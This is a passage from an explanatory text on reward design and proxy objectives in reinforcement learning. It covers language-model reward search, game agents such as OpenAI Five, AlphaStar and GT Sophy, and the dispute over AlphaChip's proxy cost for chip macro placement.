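The newest methods replace the optimization program with a language model that writes rewards as code. Given a description of the task, the model writes several reward functions. A policy is trained with each one, and the model uses the results to revise the best function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, implements 14 of these and related methods in one framework, BIRD, and compares six of them on 21 robot tasks. Most searches tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies.

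A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved policy with the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
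- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its earlier work

With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, about one useless choice would appear to help by chance, so this short list may still include one that doesn't help. Many of the ideas that didn't make the list came from published methods, and others were the researchers' own. Still, combining a few simple choices produced the two best methods in the comparison, and they stayed ahead on tasks that weren't used to develop them.

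Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Later rewards also didn't become more like the benchmark's own reward. Across 40 combinations of method and task in Meta-World, they moved significantly closer to it in one and further away in ten. How close a reward was to the benchmark's had almost no relation to how well the policies performed.

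With the total fixed at 16 candidate rewards, how the language model produced them usually made little difference either. On seven of ten tasks, results were similar whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised one reward 16 times. On three of the harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback helps when the first attempts fail. A method that trained about a tenth as many policies did worse than the others, but by less than the researchers had expected.

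### Cost and the risk of overfitting

The methods differ greatly in how much training they use and what they require. The tasks differ too, so the amounts of training give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Training in one search | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRL for navigation | 1,000 agents, 5 million steps each | A score for each finished policy |
| Capture the Flag | 30 agents, 2 billion steps each | Frequent results during training |
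| Learned intrinsic reward | 1 agent, 50 million steps, for each setting tried | Task reward in the training data, and access to the algorithm's gradients |
| Joint tuning | Equivalent of 80 or 133 full runs | A score for each policy, including partly trained ones |
| Language models in BIRD | 40 agents, usually 1 million steps each | A score or a judge, and a written description |

All of them can overfit, and more easily when the search is large. The best of 1,000 equally good candidates scores about 3.24 standard deviations too high on average, roughly twice the error for the best of ten. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed half the time and the program tests each on 50 episodes. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the winner will appear to succeed about 73% of the time.

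Dierkes and colleagues repeated each search five times and retrained each winner with ten new seeds. This corrects for luck but not for dependence on the algorithm, since all ten agents used the same algorithm. A reward from Capture the Flag would be especially hard to reuse, because its weights kept changing to suit the agents' current skill and opponents.

### The outer objective becomes the specification

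An automated search doesn't need a person to judge each policy, but someone still has to write F. If F differs from what people want, the difference affects which reward the search chooses. A program that tries hundreds of rewards is also more likely than a person to find one that produces a high score on F without producing what people want.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a simulated humanoid should push a package gently to a target. A language-model search that used the success rate as its score produced a robot that threw the package to the target, which counted as success because the score depended only on where the package ended up. Their own method, which has a vision-language model watch recordings and rate how well the robot followed each part of the instruction, produced a gentle push.

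Such a judge makes its own errors. In BIRD's tests, a vision-language model's ratings of the best policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly twice as much as people's ratings did. The methods that used a score had another problem outside Meta-World, because the score came from the benchmark's own dense reward, which an agent can satisfy on HumanoidBench without walking.

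The outer objective can be sparse because the search needs only one number per policy, whereas the agent needs frequent feedback. The designer can therefore write the outer objective to match the task more closely, without having to compromise between fidelity and learnability in a single function. Dierkes and colleagues point out that such objectives are often easy to define. One example is the time a spacecraft takes to land.

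This works only if some of the trained policies succeed. Capture the Flag is an ideal case because someone wins nearly every game, so even poor players can be ranked. In the navigation task, some goals were close enough for a weak policy to reach. But when Faust and colleagues wanted a humanoid to stand up to a height of about 1.4 metres, few agents managed it. Others learned to sit up or rise to one knee, and a pass-or-fail objective would have scored them the same as an agent that lay still. They used the height reached instead, which gives the search more information but is again a substitute for the task itself. When they used the standard return as the objective, the resulting humanoid stood up, fell over and stood up again.

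A sparse objective also needs enough test episodes to catch rare failures. Suppose a search for the parcel robot scores each policy by its average task return over 50 trips. A careful robot delivers in 20 minutes and collides once in 1,000 trips, for a true return of 60 − 20 − 20 = 20. A reckless one delivers in 15 minutes but collides once in 100 trips, for a true return of 60 − 15 − 200 = −155. The reckless robot has a 61% chance of completing all 50 trips without a collision. If it does, it scores 45, while the careful robot can't score more than 40. With 500 trips, the reckless robot's chance of avoiding a collision falls below 1%, but in a search over 1,000 equally reckless policies, about seven would still record no collisions.

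## Reward design in large game-playing agents

In most competitive games, everyone agrees that the task metric is how often the agent wins. Designers therefore know what they want before they write a reward, and any reward they add beyond those for winning and losing is there to help the agent learn.

OpenAI Five, a well-documented example, plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it over ten months, mostly through games against itself (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

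A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 actions for each hero, so a win at the end gives the agent little help in working out which actions mattered. The team added rewards for 20 kinds of event. They chose the weights once, from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
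| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Regaining all of one's health | 2 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | One hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6 because the agent is already rewarded for the large amounts of gold and experience that a kill brings. The penalty lowers the total to correct for counting the same success more than once.

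Health counts for more when a hero has little left. At a fraction x of full health, its value is x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴, so losing the first tenth reduces that value by 0.10, and losing the last tenth reduces it by 0.44.

Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but acknowledge that its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero that loses gold keeps the reward for having gained it, whereas under potential-based shaping it would lose that reward too.

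### The reward for one kill

Before the algorithm receives these rewards, the program adjusts them in three ways.

Heroes become much stronger during a game, so later stages produce more reward, and the agent would learn mainly from those stages. To correct this, the program multiplies every reward, except the one for winning, by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 20 minutes the factor is 0.36, and after 45 minutes it is about 0.10.

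The second adjustment, *team spirit*, shares rewards between teammates. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

where τ is between 0 and 1. With no sharing, a hero has little reason to help a teammate. With complete sharing, it is hard to tell whose action earned the reward.

Finally, the program subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. Only one team can win, so anything that helps one side should count against the other. Without this step, two teams that left each other alone and collected gold could both earn high returns.

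Suppose that 20 minutes into a game, a hero kills an enemy and gains 300 units of gold and 400 of experience (invented amounts). The killer's own reward is 300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 2. The victim's is −1, leaving aside the lost health. Multiplying by 0.36 gives 0.72 and −0.36, so the team averages are 0.144 and −0.072. The other two adjustments then give:

| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
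|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Each of the killer's teammates | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Victim | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.22 |
| Each of the victim's teammates | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.22 |

Whatever the value of τ, the killer's team gains 1.08 in total and the other team loses 1.08.

Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to end up sharing rewards fully (τ = 1), because only the team's success matters. In small tests, however, unskilled agents learned fastest with no sharing, and somewhat better ones learned fastest with τ = 0.5, so they raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. This resembles annealing a shaping reward, except that the rewards for events stayed in place until the end.

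### Training on wins alone

In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a scale on which an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105. The agent reached 155, which surprised the researchers, though it needed far more training than an agent with the full reward. It played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

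The two agents in the comparison also had different discount factors. The agent with the full reward looked about 180 seconds ahead, so a win 45 minutes away kept less than a millionth of its value. The researchers extended this to an hour for the agent trained on wins alone, so the same win kept almost half its value. The full reward let the agent learn while looking only a few minutes ahead.

The agent trained only on wins learned to play competently, but nobody knows whether such an agent could reach 254, the score of the version that beat the world champions. The Capture the Flag agents learned nothing from wins alone.

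A reward for winning is easier to learn from when the agent plays against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the agent, so even a beginner wins about half its games. The agent still has to find out which of the 20,000 actions in a game produced the win.

### What search and human games supply

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from wins and losses alone. It played against itself, and before each move it searched ahead through possible continuations, using its neural network to judge the positions. The program then trained the network to predict the winner and the result of the search.

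Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, but the search spends three quarters of its effort on move B because the positions after it look better. The program then trains the network to give B a probability of 75%. Search therefore provides feedback on every move, which a designer would otherwise want a shaping reward to provide. Unlike a shaping reward, this feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about good play.

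This works well in Go because a game has only about 150 moves, both players see the whole board, and the program can try out a move and take it back. In Dota 2, much of the map is hidden, and a hero has 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 in Go.

StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, also hides information and has a huge number of possible actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used human games to train their agent, AlphaStar, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar's task reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting, so that it matches the real goal exactly.

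Such a reward makes new strategies hard to discover. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would need to take thousands of suitable actions before the change paid off. AlphaStar therefore used human games in three ways:

- The agent first learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games.
- During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its choices moved away from those of the imitating policy.
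- It also received extra rewards, called *pseudo-rewards*, for following a strategy drawn from a human game. These compared the order of its first 20 buildings and units with the human's, and the things it had built over the whole game. Each kind was active only a quarter of the time.

The agent estimated the value of each pseudo-reward separately from the chance of winning. In its final tests against people, it chose its own strategy and ranked above 99.8% of human players.

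The researchers tested these additions in shorter training runs on one map. The ratings below are on the Elo scale used in chess.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Also the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| Also human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human games scored below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent. The last step added 140 points, enough to win about 69% of games against the previous version. This step both gave the agent a human strategy as an input and rewarded it for following one, so the gain may not come from the pseudo-rewards alone.

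AlphaStar also needed more than ordinary self-play, which can produce cycles where agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals and colleagues kept a league of past and present agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. These opponents revealed faults that a designer might otherwise have tried to correct with extra rewards.

### Gran Turismo, where winning isn't enough

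In car racing, the metric is open to dispute because a driver should finish first but also race fairly, and human judges called stewards decide what is fair. GT Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the realistic racing game *Gran Turismo*, had to race fairly as well as win.

Lap time gives a racing agent no feedback until the end of a lap, so Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded progress around the track instead. Their agent beat the fastest of more than 50,000 human players in solo driving. As *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) explains, the program finds the point on the track's centre line that corresponds to the car's position and measures how far that point has moved since the last step. The agent can earn this reward without driving on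 the centre line, so it can choose its own route through a corner.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) used the same progress reward for GT Sophy, with penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall and losing grip. Replacing the progress reward with a fixed penalty per step made laps more than two seconds slower. Removing the penalty for leaving the track slowed laps from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds and reduced the share of laps that stayed within the track limits from 98% to 90%.

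With other cars on the track, rewarding progress alone wasn't enough. An agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. The researchers added a reward for gaining distance on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it, so dropping back and passing again earns nothing extra. Against copies of GT Sophy, a team of four agents scored about 14.9 points per race without this term and 19.7 with it.

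### Writing down sportsmanship

Collisions were much harder to handle because the game detects when two cars touch, but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the penalties changed.

The team first penalized every collision, and the agent became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way. When the penalty was very large, it pulled off to the side, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The parcel robot stayed in its depot for the same reason.

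The team then tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. With every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public race, in July 2021, it was pushing opponents out of the way in tests against expert drivers.

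For the race, the team added three penalties together:

- a small one for any contact, whoever was to blame
- one for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed
- on one track, another for collisions that the agent had probably caused, such as swerving into a car on a straight

The first penalty closed the loopholes, and the others punished bad driving more heavily without making the agent avoid all contact. If the agent hits a car from behind at 10 metres per second, the second penalty is 25 times as large as at 2 metres per second.

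GT Sophy lost the July event to four top drivers, 86 points to 70. Its cars received a warning and two penalties for collisions, while the humans received one penalty. GT Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) lists the main changes the team made between the races. They changed the neural network, what the agent could observe, the situations it practised, its training opponents and the tests used to select the final policy. The list includes no new reward term.

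One fault in July was that the agent drove too slowly when another car was about 60 metres ahead. The team found that it had rarely met a car at that distance in training, so they added practice in catching up. A designer who looked only at the reward might have blamed the collision penalties and reduced them instead.

The choice of training opponents also affected sportsmanship, even with the reward unchanged. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars, and they lost. The first penalty, which applied to any contact, had made GT Sophy timid. It no longer did, partly because the agent now practised with better opponents and drove more skilfully. Wurman and colleagues also tested agents without some of the collision penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged them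 much too unsporting.

### Automating the reward for the same game

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced most of this work with a search. They gave a language model a short instruction, to win races while following the rules and being a good sport. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, and their program trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared every pair of agents using video and driving data. One of the researchers then watched the winning agent and wrote comments for the next round.

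In tests, each agent started last of 20 cars. It counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The researchers ran each kind of search ten times.

| Search | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
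| Five rewards per round, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made the search more reliable. Most of the agents without them failed by exceeding the limits on contact and leaving the track, so the comments seem to have been needed most for the disputed part of the task.

Those limits don't fully measure sportsmanship either, because unfair blocking, one of GT Sophy's early faults, may involve no contact. The vision-language model's choices matched those of human judges 74% of the time, close to the 79% agreement among the judges. With video alone, the model's agreement with the judges fell to 63%.

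The program used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to choose which five rewards to train agents on. This probably helped little, because the coefficient reliably predicted which agent would be better only after about 100 comparisons, and four rounds produced only 40. A reward's similarity to GT Sophy's had almost no relation to how well its agent raced. Training 20 agents for a fifth of the usual time takes as much training as four full runs, not counting the final agent.

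Another project from the same year used a human champion as its standard of fair driving. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), the researchers selected a final policy from each of three training runs. They considered only policies that spent less time in contact with other cars than the champion had in their worst race, and chose the one with the largest winning margin.

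### What a winning record leaves open

| Project | Task metric | Terms added | How the designers chose them | Removed or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Games won | Rewards for 20 kinds of event | Knowledge of the game | Kept; one small run without them, and tests of single parts |
| AlphaGo Zero | Games won | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AlphaStar | Games won | Rewards for following human strategies, and a penalty for unusual play | From recorded human games | Kept during training; tested in smaller runs |
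| GT Sophy | Race points and stewards' decisions | Progress, passing, staying on track, collisions | Trial and error, with advice from drivers and stewards | Kept; several tested by removal |
| Ma and colleagues | Finishing place, with limits on contact and leaving the track | Terms written by a language model | Search with human comments | Compared whole searches, not single terms |

The four projects that added terms all measured success by something other than the training reward. A winning record is therefore good evidence that the added terms, taken together, didn't prevent strong play, but much weaker evidence for any one of them. For example, the OpenAI Five team added a penalty for being in the wrong part of the map because all five heroes tended to stay together, which earned reward quickly but left resources elsewhere uncollected. When the team later trained agents without the penalty,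 they found it had made little difference.

A shaped reward can also keep an agent that wins nearly all its games from improving further. While fixing a bug, a member of the OpenAI team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The changed agent won about 55% of its games against the original but earned about the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had never found the improvement.

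## A substitute objective for chip layout and the dispute over it

The game-playing projects could measure success easily, because every game ends with a result. Chip designers also broadly agree on what makes a good layout, but measuring it takes hours. Google researchers therefore trained an agent on a substitute measure that a computer can calculate quickly. Since 2021, researchers have argued about whether the agent's layouts are better than those of older methods.

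### Placing the large blocks on a chip

A chip design contains *macros*, which are large ready-made parts such as memory arrays, and a far larger number of small logic gates called *standard cells*. In macro placement, the designer positions the macros on a fixed rectangle so that they don't overlap and everything else fits around them. Software then places the standard cells, builds the network that carries the clock signal and routes the wires.

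Designers judge the result by its power consumption, area and timing. Each signal has to arrive within one clock cycle. Its *slack* is the time left over, which is negative if the signal is late. *Worst negative slack* is the slack of the latest signal, and *total negative slack* is the sum of the slacks of all late signals. Markov (2024) explains in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that timing is hard to predict before routing because it depends on later choices, such as which wires take a detour.

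Chen and Han (2026) tested ten circuits in *PPAPlace*. The full process took an average of 3.7 hours per layout, while estimating the wirelength took less than a minute. Google's released code trains for 200 iterations of 256 episodes, and each episode produces one layout. At 3.7 hours each, running the full process on all 51,200 layouts would take about 22 years on one machine, or about a month on 256 machines.

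### The proxy cost and its weights

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published Google's method in *Nature* in 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip. The program divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. The agent places the macros one at a time, and then a quick method positions the clusters by treating connections roughly like springs. The agent's reward is minus the *proxy cost* of the finished layout. The proxy makes the reward faster to compute, but it is still sparse.

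The paper and the released code left parts of the calculation unclear, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed it:

$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wirelength} + \gamma \times \text{density} + \lambda \times \text{congestion}$$

The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points and adding the rectangle's width and height. It divides each sum by the width plus height of the chip, then averages the results over all the groups. Density is the average for the fullest 10% of grid cells. Congestion estimates how much of the available wiring space the macros and wires take up, averaged over the highest 5% of values. None of the three terms measures timing.

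The weights have changed over time:

| Source | Density weight γ | Congestion weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* paper, as quoted by Cheng and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Default in the released code | 1 | 0.5 |
| Google engineers' advice, followed in later tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### A low cost and a slow processor

The same group repeated and extended its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which it revised in March 2026. One test design was BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in an open 45-nanometre technology called NanGate45. The researchers made six layouts of it and ran each through a commercial tool to the end of routing. The table sorts the layouts by proxy cost with both weights at 0.5. The column for the *Nature* weights is recalculated from the same three components.

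| Layout | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Proxy cost | With *Nature* weights | Routed wire | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.054 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 0.070 | 28.9 m | −3,012.8 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.066 | 0.755 | 1.053 | 0.970 | 0.084 | 33.2 m | −1,486.5 ns |
| Commercial placer | 0.050 | 0.882 | 1.066 | 1.024 | 0.069 | 23.1 m | −356.2 ns |
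| AlphaChip, from scratch | 0.096 | 0.790 | 1.132 | 1.057 | 0.115 | 47.8 m | −1,203.4 ns |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 0.050 | 1.049 | 1.153 | 1.151 | 0.072 | 26.9 m | −868.0 ns |
| Human expert | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 | 0.078 | 25.9 m | −321.9 ns |

*Simulated annealing* is a search method from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help, and sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck. Its proxy cost and the human expert's work out as

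$$0.054 + 0.5 \times 0.711 + 0.5 \times 0.936 \approx 0.878$$

$$0.054 + 0.5 \times 1.158 + 0.5 \times 1.260 = 1.263$$

The wirelength terms are equal, so the whole gap comes from density and congestion. But the commercial tool routed both layouts without breaking any design rules, and the human layout needed 10% less wire. Its total negative slack was also about nine times smaller. The target clock cycle was 1.3 nanoseconds. The worst signal was 0.230 nanoseconds late in the annealed layout and 0.097 nanoseconds late in the human one, so the layouts could run at about 654 and 716 megahertz, respectively.

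The proxy cost and total negative slack rank only two of the 15 pairs of layouts in the same order. With the *Nature* weights, they agree on eight pairs, and the proxy cost's agreement with routed wirelength rises from six pairs to 12. The weights therefore matter a lot, but six layouts are too few to choose weights from, and the optimizers used weights of 0.5.

Bad luck probably explains part of the ninefold difference in slack. In the 2023 tests, an earlier version of annealing produced six layouts of this design with different random seeds. Their proxy costs ranged only from 0.921 to 0.931, but their total negative slack ranged from −472.5 to −1,880.5 nanoseconds. The human layout still beat all six on both timing and wirelength.

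The updated tests cover three processor designs, each in three technologies. Annealing's layout has a lower proxy cost than the human layout in all nine cases, but the human layout has less total negative slack in seven and shorter wires in six.

In some comparisons, the proxy and the final result agree. For BlackParrot in an open 7-nanometre technology, the layouts from annealing and AlphaChip rank the same way on every measure shown:

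| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire | Power | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 m | 1,547 mW | −424.8 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.9 m | 1,569 mW | −1,448.6 ns |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.044 | 11.4 m | 1,609 mW | −2,043.7 ns |

The human layout has a proxy cost of 1.186, worse than all three, but it has better wirelength, power and total negative slack than any of them. The proxy may work better for comparing layouts from programs that optimize it on the same grid than for comparing those layouts with ones made another way.

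### How closely the proxy follows the finished chip

Cheng and colleagues also compared many layouts of one processor, Ariane, all made by AlphaChip without pre-training. They used Kendall's τ, the measure of rank agreement used earlier to compare rewards across algorithms.

| Final measure | 2023: 15 layouts, 45 nm | Updated: 30 layouts, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 |
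| Standard-cell area | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total negative slack | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A τ of 0.40 means the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%. By chance alone, τ typically falls about 0.13 above or below zero with 30 layouts, and about 0.19 with 15. So only the updated results for wirelength and power stand out clearly from chance.

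Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, objected to the first of these studies in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They point out that the correlations were weak but positive for everything except area, which their method treats as a fixed limit. They argue that useful training objectives, such as next-word prediction in language models, often correlate weakly with the real goal. They also object that the study used a single 45-nanometre design, for which the weights probably needed adjusting, and left out every layout with a proxy cost above 0.9.

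The updated study used a 7-nanometre technology but still examined only one design and excluded layouts with a proxy cost of 1.0 or more. Such a cutoff usually weakens a correlation because the remaining layouts span a narrower range of costs. The proxy may well distinguish terrible layouts from decent ones, but a trained agent mostly produces low-cost layouts, and among those, proxy cost barely predicts timing.

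Other placement programs have a similar problem. According to Chen and Han, the ChiPBench benchmark took layouts of 20 circuits from six AI placement methods through the full design process. All six did worse on the final measures than the standard placer in an open-source design tool. The correlation between macro wirelength and worst negative slack was only −0.08, though this doesn't test the density and congestion terms in AlphaChip's proxy.

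### Whether reinforcement learning optimizes it better

An algorithm could be the best available at lowering the proxy cost even if that cost is a poor measure of the chip's quality. The dispute over reinforcement learning therefore has to be settled with different evidence from the dispute over the proxy.

The *Nature* paper said that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those made by people. It compared AlphaChip with RePlAce and human designers on five blocks of Google's TPU chips. AlphaChip had the best worst-case slack on all five, but the best total slack on only two. Markov argues that the paper shouldn't have credited these timing results to a method that doesn't optimize timing, at least without testing whether they were due to chance.

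Cheng and colleagues' 2023 tests found that annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on four of six modern cases and on all 17 of an older set of IBM circuits. Goldie and colleagues replied that the tests hadn't run their method properly. The updated tests changed the set-up in response:

| Objection | 2023 tests | Updated tests |
|---|---|---|
| No practice on other chips first | None | Google's released pre-trained model, and the group's own pre-training |
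| Too little computing power (*Nature* used 512 data-collecting processes and 16 GPUs) | 26 processes, 8 GPUs | 256 processes, 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | 200 iterations | 400 iterations in most runs, with repeats after failures |
| Outdated technology | 45 and 12 nm | Also 7 nm, including Google's one public test design |

The group kept eight GPUs because an earlier Google paper had recommended that set-up, with the same batch size as in *Nature*. It also argues that using fewer processes to collect data only slows training.

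Annealing still reached a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip's best results were on MemPool Group, the largest design, where one of its versions had the lowest proxy cost in all three technologies. The pre-trained version had less total negative slack than annealing in six cases. The commercial placer, which doesn't optimize this proxy, had the shortest routed wires in eight cases.

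Annealing used far less computing than AlphaChip. If one GPU counts as ten processors, fine-tuning AlphaChip on BlackParrot in NanGate45 took about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing took about 900 and the commercial placer took fewer than three.

On Google's public design, the gap in proxy cost was small, with annealing at 0.750 and AlphaChip at 0.761. On a version four times as large, with 532 macros, annealing scored 0.693 and AlphaChip 0.707. AlphaChip took 189 hours on the larger version, while annealing took ten hours.

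The two sides also disagree about how much pre-training helps. In the *Nature* paper, an untrained agent took 48 hours on Ariane to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six hours. Cheng and colleagues found that both took a similar time on their versions of Ariane. On the design with 532 macros, though, the agent failed to learn from scratch but succeeded after pre-training. Google's released model was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which may prepare an agent better for new TPU blocks than for public processor designs. Outsiders can't test this because Google hasn't released the blocks.

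The updated tests also don't measure the best current version of Google's method. Goldie and colleagues now recommend a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left it out of the published comparison because they wanted to test the 2021 claims.

The strongest evidence for AlphaChip comes from Google itself. Goldie and colleagues describe a May 2020 study of 20 TPU blocks in which engineers ranked layouts by final measures without knowing which method had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The study did not use the proxy, but Google hasn't published its data, and Goldie and colleagues say software licences prohibit public comparisons with the commercial tools.

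Google also uses the method in production. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. Google has good reason to keep poor layouts out of such expensive hardware, so its use of AlphaChip is evidence that the layouts are good, but not that they are better than what well-tuned annealing would have produced.

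### The addendum and the expression of concern

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper saying that its editors were investigating doubts about the performance claims. Kahng, who had written a commentary welcoming the paper in the same issue, retracted it that month. According to Goldie and colleagues, the investigation and a second round of peer review ended in their favour in April 2024, with an editor writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting".

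That September, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google released the pre-trained model at the same time. The paper remains published. Markov says the addendum resolves none of the major concerns, partly because its additional result comes from another unpublished TPU block.

Markov's article in *Communications of the ACM* is itself under investigation. It draws on the 2023 assessment and *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished study by Google researchers, and accuses the *Nature* authors of misreporting and selecting favourable results. Goldie and colleagues deny this. They say Markov failed to disclose co-authoring *Stronger Baselines* and working for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also say a Google committee found that the study's experiments didn't support its conclusions.

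ACM has placed an expression of concern on the article while it investigates the content and how openly the article disclosed its author's interests. The notice was still there in 2026. The notice doesn't affect Cheng and colleagues' measurements, which other researchers can check because the code and most of the test designs are public. Outside researchers have reproduced the annealing results.

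### Objectives closer to the finished chip

Designers can use estimates between a proxy that takes seconds and a full evaluation that takes hours. Chen and Han made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits and measured how well estimates at different stages predicted the final ranking by worst negative slack.

| Estimate | Average rank correlation with the final result | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
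| Wirelength | −0.03 | Under 0.01 |
| Timing before building the clock network | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after building the clock network | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1, by definition | 3.7 |

Global routing plans the approximate course of each wire. Stopping after this step takes about a twentieth of the time and preserves most of the ranking, with a correlation of at least 0.78 on every circuit. If AlphaChip used this timing estimate as its reward, 51,200 episodes would take about 40 hours on 256 machines. That would be a lot of computation but possible, at least for circuits of this size.

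Chen and Han instead trained a neural network to predict these timing results from a layout. Because the network is differentiable, a placement program can calculate how moving each part would change the predicted timing. On five circuits not used in training, the method improved worst negative slack by 22% and total negative slack by 51% compared with the open-source tool's standard placer. The network's rankings were still far from perfect (Kendall's τ of 0.31), so designers would need to check the layouts with real routing.

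Designers can also use the fast proxy for the search and choose the final layout by its routed results, much as earlier sections described training a policy with shaping and selecting it by the task metric. In the updated tests, ten annealing runs on the 7-nanometre version of Ariane had proxy costs between 0.912 and 0.943. The run with the lowest cost had a total negative slack of −95.7 nanoseconds, while another with a cost of 0.923 had −37.3. Designers who routed all ten would find the better layout, but would need nine more evaluations than if they routed only the one with the lowest proxy cost.

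### A contest scored by proxy cost

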